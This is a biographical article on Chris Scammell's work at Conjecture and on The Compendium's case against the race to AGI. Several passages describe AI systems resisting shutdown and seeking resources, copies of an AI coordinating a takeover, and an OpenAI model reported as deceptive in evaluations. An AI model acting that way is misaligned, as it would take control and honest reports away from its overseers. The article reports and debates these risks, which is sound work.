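# Chris Scammell: from strategy and operations at Conjecture to the Buddhism &amp; AI Initiative

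## From a New York hedge fund to an AI safety startup, up to spring 2022

Chris Scammell worked for about three years at Conjecture, an AI safety startup in London, and was its chief operating officer (COO) by the time he left in 2025. He now co-leads the Buddhism & AI Initiative, which tries to involve Buddhist communities in shaping AI. When the project went public in August 2025, he introduced himself in *The Buddhism & AI Initiative* as "recently COO of Conjecture". He has published little under his own name alone and is not a famous researcher. His career is of interest because he helped run a company whose founders became outspoken critics of the race to AGI, and he put his name to several of their texts before taking the same worry to a religious audience.

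Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that humans can do. The race to AGI is the competition among companies, and increasingly states, to build it first. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Conjecture's founders set out to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. They feared that if somebody built a superintelligence before anybody had solved alignment, people might be unable to correct a system better than they are at planning, persuasion and science.

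### Colby College, Bodh Gaya and D. E. Shaw

Very little is public about Scammell's life before 2022. The fullest account of his education is a short biography that AI and Faith, an organisation for religious engagement with AI, published when he joined it as an adviser. The biography is undated but lists him as COO of Conjecture, so it must come from his time in that job. He graduated summa cum laude from Colby College in Maine with a Bachelor of Arts in computer science, anthropology and philosophy. He also attended the Carleton-Antioch Buddhist Studies Program in Bodh Gaya, the Indian town where, by tradition, the Buddha reached enlightenment.

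After college he worked in the Office of the COO at D. E. Shaw & Co., a New York hedge fund. The biography doesn't include dates or a description of the job. A COO's office normally handles a firm's operations rather than its investments, so his work was probably closer to what he later did at Conjecture than "hedge fund" suggests. Nothing in the biography suggests that he had a research job in machine learning, despite his computer science degree.

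Scammell came to AI safety through his housemates. In 2021, according to a late 2025 Religion News Service profile, *A new group of Buddhist technologists is working to shape the future*, he was working at the fund in Manhattan and living with two friends, machine learning engineers who later became prominent voices in AI research. That winter the three began drafting an essay called "Simulators" under the alias Janus. In the spring of 2022 the two engineers joined the founding team of Conjecture, and Scammell was then invited to join.

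### Who wrote "Simulators"

The essay itself credits Scammell with a smaller part. It was published in September 2022 on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the discussion of alignment, with "janus" as the only name in the byline. The author writes as "I" throughout and, in the acknowledgements, thanks eight people for feedback on drafts, with Scammell listed first. According to the same note, the work was done at Conjecture, which he and his friends joined only in 2022.

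So Religion News Service lists Scammell as one of the writers, although the essay itself lists him as a reader. At the time, two people at Conjecture shared the name Janus, which fits the two engineers and leaves no obvious role for a third person. Someone who lived in Janus's group house in 2023 wrote *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, an introduction to a printed collection of Janus's posts. It describes Janus as a single person who had spent hundreds of hours experimenting with GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and does not mention Scammell.

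The accounts may not conflict. The three housemates may have begun the work together over a winter, and one or two of them may then have written the version that people read. The dates allow for this. In its first public statement, in April 2022, Conjecture had already promised a series of posts on simulators and referred to an earlier blog post with preliminary thoughts, so the idea was circulating months before the essay appeared. Still, the published text supports crediting Scammell only for feedback. It seems safest to describe Scammell as someone who was there at the start and read the drafts, and to credit Janus as the author.

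Religion News Service also misleadingly describes "Simulators" as an early critique of large language models. The essay contains plenty of worry about where such models might lead, but its purpose is to explain what kind of thing they are.

### A model that plays both sides

A language model of the GPT-3 type takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Engineers train the model on an enormous amount of human writing, adjusting it to assign higher probabilities to the tokens people wrote.

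For example, a language model might be given the score sheet of an unfinished chess game, under a heading stating that both players are eight years old and learned the rules last week. A chess engine given the same position would search for the best move, because its makers built it to win. The language model continues the document. The next move in a game like this is likely to be bad, so an accurate model will tend to write a bad move for White, then a bad reply for Black. If the heading described a world championship match instead, the same network, with its internal numbers unchanged, should produce much better moves, up to the limit of what it has learned about chess. It writes both players' moves without trying to make either one win. If the score sheet breaks off and a newspaper report begins, the model writes as a journalist instead of continuing the players' moves.

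Janus calls the network the simulator and the things that appear in its text, such as the two children or the journalist, simulacra. The essay compares the network to the laws of physics, which govern both a falling rock and a scheming politician but don't share the politician's aims. Janus concludes that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill up to its own limit, and calls this the prediction orthogonality thesis. For example, a better model of chess players is also better at imitating a weak player when the document calls for one.

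This mattered for alignment because its theory was developed before models like GPT existed. Researchers had spent the 2010s arguing about imagined designs, among them agents, which pursue a goal in the world, and oracles, which answer a question and then wait for the next one. In *Janus' Simulators*, Scott Alexander summarised the essay for a wider audience and said bluntly that language models like GPT are none of these things. It makes sense to ask what a chess engine is trying to achieve, since the program and the player are the same thing, but with a language model the answer depends on which character it is writing.

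Janus makes clear in the essay that none of this makes a language model safe. A simulated character that plans a crime can produce a usable plan, which can hurt people even though the underlying network had no criminal intent. Janus wanted a vocabulary that let researchers discuss the danger without first assuming that the whole system had a single goal.

Scammell has linked the idea to his religion. He told Religion News Service that some Buddhist schools hold that individual beings arise out of a larger pool of consciousness, and that a large language model is metaphorically the same sort of thing. He warned that this was a vast oversimplification.

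### How the essay fared

"Simulators" found many readers, and some wrote that it had cleared up a confusion they could not have named before. The company where Janus finished it was less enthusiastic. In November 2022, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022), in *Conjecture*, a retrospective on the firm's first eight months, called the essay their most visible contribution to the understanding of GPT-like models. They noted its popularity and hoped it had sharpened people's intuitions. But they wrote that experienced alignment researchers, who had already formed their own picture of these models, "didn't find the framing helpful". They added that the company had put months of work into what was mostly a single output, and that progress on the whole line of research had been much slower than they expected. Scammell is one of the four people who signed the retrospective.

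Janus later made a similar point, saying that the essay mostly stated obvious things for people who had not noticed them or lacked the words for them. Some critics went further and thought the central idea was wrong. They relied on an argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, that predicting text can be harder than writing it. For example, a list on the internet might give the products of pairs of prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Whoever wrote the list only had to multiply, but a model predicting the primes from the product has to factor it, which is vastly harder for large numbers. Training for prediction could therefore push a model towards abilities that none of the people it imitates had, and a reader who thinks only of simulated humans would miss this. The objection is weaker against the narrower claim that the network and its characters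 are different things and may have different aims.

ChatGPT came out a week after Conjecture's retrospective. Chatbots like it go through further training in which people's ratings reward some answers over others. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation* concedes that this upset parts of Janus's framework, because developers now trained a model to maintain one stable, helpful personality. But it defends the early work, arguing that developers still begin with a pure text predictor and that the chatbot gets most of its knowledge from that stage.

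### Conjecture in the spring of 2022

Conjecture formed in March 2022. Connor Leahy and colleagues count three founders and five early employees at the start. Leahy, who was chief executive until 2026, founded it with Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour. Leahy and Black had founded EleutherAI in 2020 with Leo Gao. EleutherAI began on a Discord server, where volunteers set out to build an open copy of GPT-3, and in February 2022 it released a model with 20 billion parameters for anyone to download. Alfour had run Marigold, a firm of more than thirty people that did core development for the cryptocurrency Tezos.

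The company announced itself publicly on 8 April. Its announcement (Conjecture, 2022) named backers including Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub; the investor Daniel Gross; Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe; Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of Tezos; Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI; and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November. The company raised roughly $10 million that year, mostly from commercial investors.

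The founders gave their reasons for funding safety research with venture capital, which is an unusual choice. They thought a for-profit company with products on the market could raise money quickly, and that attracting more investors would let it choose more freely those who supported its mission. They also kept complete control of the firm. The risk is that investors eventually want a return, and the easiest way to earn one in AI is to make models more capable. The founders responded to this risk in April by promising to train and study state-of-the-art models without pushing the frontier forward.

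They expected AGI soon, and thought that the first one would probably come out of the machine learning methods already in use. That belief shaped the research they planned, which began with three directions:

- New ways of thinking about large language models. This was the simulator idea, and it stood first on the list.
- Interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a neural network, with methods that would still work on models with many billions of parameters. One proposal was to find and edit the place where a model stores a particular fact. Another was to train a language model to label the parts of a network.
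- The history and philosophy of alignment, meaning a map of the existing approaches and a second look at ideas that researchers had dropped too early.

Adam Shimi, until then an independent researcher, was to manage another program, in which Conjecture would host outside researchers who had their own funding and run an incubator for new researchers. "Simulators" thanks Shimi, among others, for feedback. Andrea Miotti, who does not appear in the April statement, worked on AI policy at the company and later led ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Scammell signed *The Compendium* with Leahy, Alfour, Shimi and Miotti in 2024.

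The April statement advertised for engineers and researchers, especially people who had worked on supercomputers. It listed no opening for someone from hedge fund operations. Scammell joined by invitation and moved to London that year. It is unclear whether he was one of the five early employees or what his first job title was.

He explained the move only briefly, telling Religion News Service that the breakneck pace of AI development deeply concerned him, all the more because he and his friends, whom he called "relative nobodies", had so quickly found themselves with much to offer the field. He did not spell out the connection, but presumably he thought that if three housemates could come up with something important over a winter, very few people were thinking hard about systems that were improving very fast. The retrospective he signed that November weakens the example, since the experienced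 researchers turned out to have little use for what the newcomers had found. It leaves the worry largely intact, because according to the same retrospective, most of what Conjecture had tried in its first eight months had made no meaningful progress on alignment either.

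## Running Conjecture, 2022 to 2025

Religion News Service reported that Scammell was "most recently" chief operating officer in his three years at Conjecture, which implies that he had at least one earlier title. Neither that profile nor his AI and Faith biography includes an earlier title or the date he became COO.

In its July 2022 rules on secrecy, Conjecture named "Rachel and Chris" as confidants for employees who would rather not take a worry to one of the three founders. This Chris is probably Scammell. If so, this is the earliest trace of his role inside the company, and staff could go to him about the strain of the work within months of his arrival. That is a normal job for someone in operations at a small firm.

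### The infohazard policy

The rules were Conjecture's infohazard policy. The company used "infohazard" to mean information that would speed up the arrival of AGI if it spread. It expected to produce some by accident, since a researcher who learns how a neural network works may also learn how to train one faster. Its list of likely infohazards included code, new techniques, and even the company's interest in using a published method to speed up training. Employees were not to reveal that interest to outsiders, because it might draw attention to the method.

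Leahy and colleagues sorted projects into three levels: secret, private and public. Suppose a researcher studying a model's internals notices a change that would make it train faster. She asks Leahy, the company's "infohazard coordinator", to open a secret project. Leahy approves by default and has to justify a refusal. The project then gets an access document, which lists everyone who knows about it, always including Leahy, and any facts the group has agreed to share more widely.

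If the researcher wants to bring in a colleague, she first asks the project leader and then gives everyone on the list a chance to object. Leahy settles any objection, and he can veto the newcomer even if nobody objects. Members discuss the project in person where they can and keep it out of writing. The researcher may tell other colleagues that she is working on something secret, but nothing more.

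A private project is open to whole groups instead of named people, for example everyone at Conjecture and at Redwood Research, another alignment organisation. Members can't publish it or discuss it on open forums. Leahy and colleagues advised staff to use this level sparingly because its boundaries are vague. Public projects can be shared with anyone. A secret project can become private only if every member and Leahy agree. Making a private project public requires agreement from every member and from a strong majority of trusted people outside the company. The drafters were considering Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, among others, for that role.

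The coordinator knew every secret, so the company needed a line of succession for the role. Leahy came first, followed by Alfour, Black and "Adam", presumably Adam Shimi. Scammell was not included. If colleagues suspected Leahy of a deliberate leak, Alfour would judge the case. Anyone who leaked on purpose, including senior leaders, would be dismissed immediately.

The argument for all this is arithmetic. If each of 30 people independently has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 keep them is 0.99^30, or about 74%. That drops to 21% if each person's chance is 95%, and to 4% if it is 90%. So a company of fairly discreet people will probably leak if everybody knows everything. If only five people have access, at 95% each, the chance that nobody leaks is about 77%.

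These percentages are only illustrations, since nobody had measured how discreet Conjecture's staff were. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because colleagues share habits. In a company where people either all gossip or all keep quiet, the odds that nobody leaks would be somewhat better than multiplying the percentages implies. Even so, every extra person who knows a secret is another way for it to get out.

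Readers on LessWrong mostly welcomed the policy but saw practical problems. One warned that a busy coordinator could delay projects by months, because researchers would wait for permission to talk to the people who could help them. Another pointed out that the document explained how to handle a dangerous idea but gave little help in recognising one. The project leaders and Leahy still had to make that judgement. Oddly, under the voting rules, the more people know a secret, the more people have to agree before the group can relax it, even though it is already less secret.

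Conjecture had published its policy partly to encourage other organisations to adopt similar ones, but by November 2022 the policy had failed in that respect. No other organisation had publicly committed to a similar policy, and Conjecture knew of only one that had adopted such a policy privately.

It is unclear whether Scammell helped write Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). The copy on the company's website credits the firm as a whole, and the copy in EA Forum's *Information hazard*, an index of posts on the subject, appears under Leahy's name. The drafters thanked the entire staff for comments, presumably including Scammell.

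### Eight months in

Scammell signed the retrospective of 23 November 2022, in which Conjecture admitted it had made little progress on alignment. The other three signatories were the founders, so by then he was speaking for the company alongside them.

The post is unusually critical of the company's own management. Leahy and colleagues wrote that they had first approached the established funders of alignment research, which took much longer than they expected and used up time that senior people could have spent on research. Worse, the company had spent a few months shaping its research to make it easy for funders to understand, which slowed it. They concluded that they should have built products earlier and relied more on venture capital.

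The four signatories also thought Conjecture's interpretability team had spent too long perfecting its paper on polytopes, which are regions in the space of a network's internal activity. The team had proposed that polytopes might be a better unit for understanding a network than single neurons, but the signatories judged the idea's practical use to be negligible so far. Refine, the company's incubator for new researchers, had taken five participants through a pilot. They learned a lot about alignment, but the incubator did not produce the radically different research agendas it was meant to, and the company planned no second round.

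Operations went better. The company's internal processes were now stable enough for it to support other groups through fiscal sponsorship, handling their money and administration. Conjecture was doing this for a London cohort of SERI MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors, and for ARENA, which teaches the engineering skills that alignment research needs. The retrospective calls this "a bright spot" but adds that fieldbuilding, or bringing people into a research field, is not itself progress on alignment.

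The post shows that Scammell worked in one of the few areas where the company thought it had done well. It was also the part of the company closest to his background, but the post doesn't divide up the work by person, so it's unclear how much of the credit is his.

The readers who replied liked the candour more than the plans. Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, wrote that the team had turned out more competent and focused on alignment than he expected, at about the 88th percentile of outcomes he had imagined. He was uneasy about selling products, which he called "potentially like the beginning of the end", though he wasn't sure. He thought it might take three to five years of concentrated effort to make a profit, and that the company would lose its focus on alignment in the meantime. He also feared that a successful product would show how profitable machine learning can be and attract competitors.

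Pace also criticised Conjecture's attempts to get rival labs to cooperate. He thought the company was trying so hard to keep everyone friendly that nobody would say plainly that some of them might be endangering civilisation. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, disagreed with the principle, arguing that somebody has to be able to work with people whose actions they think are harmful, and that complete frankness can make this impossible. Nanda agreed with the signatories that they had not yet touched the hard core of alignment. Alex Flint, another reader, doubted the planned switch to short research sprints, since the people who had made real progress on alignment seemed to have spent a long time on the problem.

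Conjecture later moved much closer to Pace's position on frankness. In 2024 Scammell and his co-authors accused the leading labs by name in *The Compendium*.

### Hiring, products and a new research plan

On the day of the retrospective, the same four people opened a hiring round. *Conjecture Second Hiring Round* (Leahy, Black and colleagues, 2022) advertised for a machine learning engineering lead, a security lead, research engineers, a product engineer, a finance lead and a strategy analyst. The last two posts required no AI safety experience, only drive, professionalism and a record of getting things done. Scammell had come from a hedge fund, so the company was looking for more people with backgrounds like his.

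Everyone was to work in person in London, and the company would sponsor visas for every role and help with the move, which is a lot of work for an operations team. The secrecy policy had described the staff as generally young and mostly immigrants, who depended on their colleagues for most of their social life. It treated this as a security problem as well as a personal one, because a lonely employee who can't talk about work is more likely to accidentally reveal something.

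The product work would have its own brand, Lemma Labs. The company planned to build many demonstrations quickly, test them with outside users and keep the ones people liked. The signatories promised that the products would not require models beyond the state of the art, repeating the founders' public promise from April. They also said the product team would not take resources from research. The second promise was harder to keep because the company had just concluded that alignment funders could not pay for its plans.

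In February 2023 Conjecture changed its main research programme to Cognitive Emulation, a plan to build useful AI systems that reason in steps similar to human reasoning, so that people can follow the steps and know the system's limits in advance. The plan does not yet aim for a fully aligned AGI. *Conjecture (org)*, LessWrong's index of posts about the company, credits the proposal to Leahy and Alfour, not to Scammell.

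The new plan gave products and safety a common purpose, at least in theory, because a company that sells a system with known limits is also testing whether such systems work. By July the firm had also drawn a political conclusion. Conjecture's *An introduction to Alignment* (2023) argues that society should first buy time, while researchers work on keeping AI below the level of superintelligence. It calls trying to reach superintelligence by building ever larger models "reckless". But Cognitive Emulation has to compete with those larger models. If customers prefer the more capable product, a firm that limits its systems will struggle to pay for its research.

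### The Tokyo conference, March 2023

Scammell's best-documented operations work is the first Japan AI Alignment Conference, held in Tokyo on 11 and 12 March 2023 by Conjecture and Araya, a Japanese company whose chief executive is Ryota Kanai. According to the announcement, *Japan AI Alignment Conference*, the organisers wanted to introduce Japanese AI researchers to the problem of controlling advanced AI, and Western researchers to how people in Japan thought about it. A grant from the Long Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's long-term future, paid for the event and some participants' travel.

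Scammell and his colleague Katrina Joslin signed the announcement, according to LessWrong. They very probably also wrote the review that followed, *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem*, since nobody else fits the circumstantial evidence as well. A LessWrong log records that Scammell filed the review under the company's tag, and in the comments one of the review's writers takes the blame for a problem on behalf of "me/Katrina as the ops team".

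The organisers planned for 30 to 40 people, but 65 attended, 21 from the West, 27 from Japan and 17 online. They turned several more away when they ran out of room. The preparations took about three months, with half of one operations employee's time, a tenth of another's and some help from researchers. That is less than two months of full-time work by one person. Joslin was the contact on the conference website, *Event details*, so she may have been the employee who spent half her time on the preparations.

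The two companies met for an hour each week. They agreed on the goal, drew up a budget and applied for the grant, then settled the date and venue, built a website and sent invitations. They arranged equipment, food and accommodation last. The organisers also counted their guests' time, which people who run conferences often forget to do. Two days for 48 people comes to roughly 96 person-days, excluding travel, more than twice the time the staff had spent.

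In a survey afterwards, 91% of respondents said they would recommend the conference to a friend. The organisers did not say how many people responded, and a recommendation is weak evidence that anybody will do different research. Nearly all the Japanese respondents said they had learned about alignment, and most of those who answered a question on the conference's effect felt more urgency about alignment. Everybody liked the networking best, but Western participants tended to find the event less useful than Japanese participants did, and one found it useless.

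The postmortem is frank about what went wrong:

- The organisers had not checked how skilled the people they invited were, and some turned out not to be very skilled.
- RIKEN, one of Japan's leading research institutes, had an event of its own that weekend. Araya had looked for clashes but found this one only after the invitations had gone out.
- The opening talk on alignment was too fast and too technical for newcomers, while people who already knew the subject had no sessions of their own.
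- The last afternoon, when everyone met in one room to agree on next steps, produced little.
- The team bought sound and video equipment at the last minute, and the recordings were poor.

The word "alignment" also caused trouble because it translates badly into Japanese, and participants spent a lot of time discussing this. Conjecture had put a short memo on the website in both languages explaining how alignment differs from AI safety in general, but it evidently wasn't enough.

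There was a deeper disagreement behind the language. Much of the Western worry about superintelligence starts from the idea that a very capable system could have goals hostile to ours, so people must find a way to control it or shape its goals beforehand. The organisers found that many of the Japanese participants instead expected a superintelligence to be conscious and to get along with humans by default, which the organisers attributed to assumptions rooted in Buddhism and Shinto. A senior researcher from RIKEN told the conference that controlling such a system was obviously impossible but that living beside it seemed possible.

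The organisers are making a broad claim about a culture from their impression of 27 Japanese participants. A reader who knew Japanese comics supported it, writing that many Astro Boy stories are about civil rights for robots and hardly touch on the fear that robots will turn on people. But a tradition's comfort with robots doesn't make its expectation of a friendly superintelligence more likely to come true. The subject probably interested Scammell because he had studied both anthropology and Buddhism.

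The organisers ended with two possible outcomes. In World A, a few students and companies in Japan would go on chatting about alignment, but the group would not grow or contribute anything to the field. In World B, the conversations would spread and lead to valuable research. The organisers could not yet tell which world they were in, but there had been modest progress. A Slack channel for alignment in Japan had nearly 150 members, some participants were translating texts, and Araya had hired at least one researcher to work on alignment full-time. The organisers thought Conjecture should probably not hold more events like this in World A, and they were not sure it was the right host even in World B.

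*We ran an AI safety conference in Tokyo. It went really well* describes a conference that other people held in 2024. The organizers knew that experienced researchers had got little out of the 2023 event. By their count, 26 attendees were new to AI safety, 28 already belonged to its community and 13 had published research in it, with some people in more than one group. So the conversation continued without Conjecture, which counts against the bleaker half of World A. World B also required valuable research, and a well-attended conference doesn't show that any was done.

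### The 2023 critique

That summer an anonymous group called Omega published a critique of Conjecture, the second in a series on AI safety organisations. It was harsher than the company's own review. Omega argued that Conjecture had grown too fast, before it had research results to justify the growth, and that it lacked a clear plan for balancing profit against safety. Omega showed Conjecture a draft before publishing and printed the company's response with the post.

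Conjecture had already admitted part of this in its retrospective. The critics' point about profit was more damaging, because the company's answer to its funding problem was to rely more on investors and customers. The founders' control of the firm gave them some protection against investors, but not against running out of money.

The infohazard policy made the dispute harder to settle. The critics acknowledged that Conjecture might have withheld some of its research because of the policy. As outsiders, they could not rule out that it had good unpublished results, and Conjecture could not refute their criticism without publishing.

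Max H, a reader who was thinking of moving into AI safety full-time, found the series useful for anyone checking a possible employer, but was "pretty unconvinced" by its main points. He suspected they would mostly persuade people who already shared the critics' technical views. His dealings with Conjecture, which he described as very limited, had also left him with a different impression. He was right that judgements of research quality depend on technical views, but the worry about profit depends on them less.

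### From research to policy

Conjecture appears to have published less after February 2023. Its list of publications, *Latest Articles*, has 23 entries for the last nine months of 2022 and nine for January and February 2023. After the Cognitive Emulation proposal at the end of that February, only six more appeared that year. One was a survey of employees about when AGI would arrive and whether it would cause human extinction. Two were about policy, including an October proposal for an international body that would be the only one allowed to develop advanced AI, with its member states enforcing a ban on everyone else.

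In November 2022 Conjecture had admitted that it once dismissed coordination between labs as hopeless, but less than a year later it was proposing coordination between governments. Its engineering may have continued at full speed privately, since its infohazard policy gave it a reason to keep progress on Cognitive Emulation quiet. Its public work, however, had shifted from explaining neural networks to arguing that companies should stop building larger ones. *The Compendium* belongs to this later phase, the last before Scammell left.

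## The Compendium and the case against the race to AGI, 2024

In 2024 Scammell and four colleagues, Leahy, Alfour, Miotti and Shimi, tried to put their whole view of AGI into one document that anybody could read. *The Compendium*, which all five signed, explained why they thought the race to AGI could end in human extinction and what people could do to stop it. It was online by 22 November, when Leahy discussed it on a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024).

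They wrote for readers with no technical background or knowledge of AI. Most of the arguments had already appeared elsewhere, but the five felt that nobody had combined them into a single worldview. They asked readers who disagreed to say where the argument stopped convincing them, and promised to keep revising the text.

The announcement and the authors' replies to readers don't show which parts Scammell wrote, and he may have signed without agreeing with every line. When a reader asked about taking jobs in government, one of the five co-authors answered in a personal capacity because the group had different views on governance.

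### The argument

Companies have improved AI systems mostly by training them with more chips, electricity and data. The Compendium concludes that progress depends more on resources than on insight. A company with enough money can therefore keep improving its systems without understanding them.

*The Compendium* dismisses as pseudoscience most of the debate over whether AI progress can lead all the way to AGI, because nobody has a formal theory of intelligence that would show where progress must stop. It argues that without such a theory, the best guide is the trend, and AI has been overtaking people on one test after another. ControlAI's *The Race to AGI*, a shorter version of much the same argument, adds that humanity became more capable through tools, groups and methods, and that AI developers already use all three.

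The lack of a theory also means that nobody can prove the trend must continue, but it did continue after 2024. In September 2026, Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that the leading systems had in one year become far better at working on their own and at speeding up AI research.

The Compendium first describes AGI as AI that exceeds human intelligence, but its argument requires only a system that can do every task a person can do on a computer. Those tasks include AI research, so such a system could help build a better one, which would do better research, and so on to superintelligence and eventually to AI that The Compendium compares to a god.

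They think nobody could control AI that powerful, and that it could kill everyone without hating anyone, much as people have wiped out many species by reshaping the land for their own purposes. ControlAI compares humanity to the ants on a building site.

People could avoid this by solving alignment first, but the five think that would take Nobel-level breakthroughs and billions or trillions of dollars. Somebody would have to work out what people value, reconcile values that conflict, and predict the effects of an AI's actions well enough to avoid disastrous side effects. ControlAI estimates that solving alignment would take decades of research, and that the world has invested a couple of hundred million dollars in it so far.

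The five suspect there isn't enough time. They think current safety research is not on track, and that current governance can't stop the race, partly because the companies racing have co-opted much of it. They conclude that people have to oppose the race itself and build global institutions that can govern the technology.

### When AI does the research

This part of the argument fits poorly with the rest, because if progress depends more on chips and electricity than on ideas, a million AI researchers would supply plenty of ideas but no chips.

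Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which people spend 80 thinking and writing code and 20 waiting for training runs to finish. If AI does the first part a hundred times faster, the 80 days shrink to less than one, but the project still takes almost 21, so research is about five times faster. If the AI also finds a way to learn as much from one day of training runs as people learned from 20, the project takes less than two days and research is over fifty times faster. The speedup therefore depends heavily on how far clever ideas can replace computing power.

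They can replace some of it. In a footnote, the five compared the estimated $43,000 cost of training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in 2019 with a cost of $20 in 2024. A reader pointed out that the two figures were for models of different sizes, and that the larger one would cost about $250 to train. The five agreed that they had probably mixed up the sizes and promised to fix it. With the correction, the cost fell about 170-fold in five years instead of more than 2,000-fold. Cheaper hardware explains part of the drop, but human researchers found much of the saving, and AI researchers could presumably find more.

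The Compendium's timetable is bolder, with AI going from about as smart as humanity to beyond every human scientific frontier within weeks or months. That could happen if each system quickly improves the next, but the time needed to build factories and power stations and to run long experiments might hold it up. Automated research could still lead to superintelligence, only more slowly.

Speed matters because people have to check the results. The five compare humans supervising automated research to preschoolers reviewing the work of a million Einsteins. One reader thought this assumed a sudden jump, and expected something more like smart scientists reviewing slightly smarter ones, who have to reveal their unfinished thinking and have already been through a wide range of extreme tests. If the change is gradual, each generation of AI may help people check the next. The five argue that if it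 takes weeks, there may be no time for this.

Some leading researchers now take seriously the risk that AI could enter a rapid cycle of self-improvement. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, said publicly that he shared this fear, Axios reported.

Others expect AGI fairly soon. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk surveyed attendees. The 59 who agreed to have their answers shared gave a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI and 2030 for a 25% chance. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including manual work. Several respondents said they would have given earlier dates for computer work alone, which is all that the argument in *The Compendium* requires. But people who think AGI is far away are less likely to work in AI safety,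 so the sample leans towards early dates. The question also doesn't cover how quickly superintelligence would follow.

### From "unsolved" to "extinction"

An unsolved alignment problem means that nobody can guarantee a good outcome. It doesn't mean that everybody dies.

In this argument, AI causes human extinction only if four things happen: AI becomes extremely powerful without hitting a scientific barrier, governments fail to ban it, its goals lead it to destroy humanity, and people fail to detect the danger and switch it off in time. Moderate disagreements about each step produce very different estimates of the overall risk. Somebody who gives each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets 0.7^4, or about 24%. Chances of 90% each give about 66%, and chances of 50% give about 6%.

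The February survey found that kind of spread among people who work on AI risk professionally. Respondents put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at anywhere from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. One respondent put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance that people would permanently lose power.

Several readers thought *The Compendium* was weakest on the AI's goals. One complained that its central argument was a metaphor that could also support the opposite conclusion, since humans drove animals extinct but, as they learned more, also created nature reserves and began trying to bring back the mammoth. Another noted that current chatbots understand human values fairly well and mostly act on them, and asked why small differences in values should become deadly as systems grow more powerful.

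Writers on AI risk usually answer that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without the risk of being switched off. A system told to prove theorems would prove more of them with more computers, and people who might shut it down would be an obstacle. This argument gives a reason to expect conflict even when the goal is harmless. It is much weaker if the system also cares about people or accepts correction, but whether developers can build such a system is the alignment problem.

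Another critic disputed the idea that the powerful always control the weak. In most countries the army could overthrow the government but usually doesn't, even though nobody can read or edit a general's mind. A second reader replied that a coup is hard because many people have to cooperate, and any of them might report the plot. A third said that a billion copies of an AI would have the same difficulty. But a fourth pointed out that copies of one system may share nearly the same values and could coordinate much more easily than soldiers, which makes the army comparison less reassuring.

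The authors accepted some of this criticism. They replied that several people, technical readers much more often than others, had found the part on extinction too thin. They said they were working on better arguments. They were less willing to change the tone. When a reader suggested admitting early how crazy the claim sounds, one author answered that hedging can make writers seem more uncertain and defensive than they are.

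Losing control of AI is also different from going extinct. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Leonard Dung makes an academic version of the case, using four premises that cover AI's potential near-term capabilities, the incentives to build it and the difficulty of alignment. Dung concludes that humanity will permanently lose power by 2100, and gives extinction as one example of how this could happen. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has estimated that extinction is only around 25% likely even if AI takes over, but expects about half of the people alive to die. Christiano wrote that if people permanently lose control of superintelligence, "most people could die".

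*The Compendium* calls such systems an extinction risk, which is easier to defend than the claim in *The Race to AGI* that they would wipe out humanity by default. The weaker claim is still enough to argue against building them, since a one-in-ten chance of a crash would ground any aircraft. One of the authors' critics remarked that nobody should have to prove that a superintelligence will kill everyone before objecting to it.

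### What the companies believe

Scammell and his co-authors accuse the companies in the race of undermining regulation, cutting corners on safety and stoking conflict between nations to justify going faster. Some of their evidence was weak. They quoted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as saying that it generally avoided publishing certain work in order not to speed up progress, and they treated the release of Claude as contradicting this. A reader looked up the passage and found that it was about publishing research. Anthropic went on to explain that it held back the first Claude in 2022 and released it once the gap with other public models had narrowed. The reader was right about the quotation, although releasing strong models can still add to the race.

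A similar dispute arose over o1, an OpenAI model that some evaluators had reported as deceptive. The five cited doubts about that report as an example of how people explain away warning signs. A reader objected that the doubts were reasonable because the evaluators had induced the behaviour in a test of the model's abilities. The five promised to recheck the evidence and change the wording.

The Compendium also calls the companies' safety policies reactive. Another reader disagreed, since responsible scaling policies define dangerous levels of ability before any model reaches them and require safeguards once one does. One of its five authors raised a better objection in a reply to someone else, asking what the full plan was, since a company can define those levels in advance and still not know what to do when a model reaches them.

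Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said much the same in September 2026. According to Axios, he said that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. He was supporting Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading labs of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%.

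This supports The Compendium's claim that safety research is not on track. It fits less well with ControlAI's description of the people building AGI as a tiny minority with delusions, because some of them evidently see the danger clearly. ControlAI also suggests a more believable motive, that each company fears somebody worse will build AGI first. People can sincerely fear both that and extinction, and still keep building.

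### What the five asked for

Governments have the same motive. One reader worried that a plan for Western countries to get ahead and use their lead to make AGI safe would start a race with China without providing enough time. *The Compendium* rejects racing altogether. ControlAI's *What is AI Extinction Risk?* argues that if nobody can control a superintelligence, the winner of the race merely hands control to the machine. This is a good argument for a government that believes alignment is out of reach, but one that expects to solve alignment in time still has a reason to race. The political argument against racing therefore depends on the technical argument that alignment won't be solved in time.

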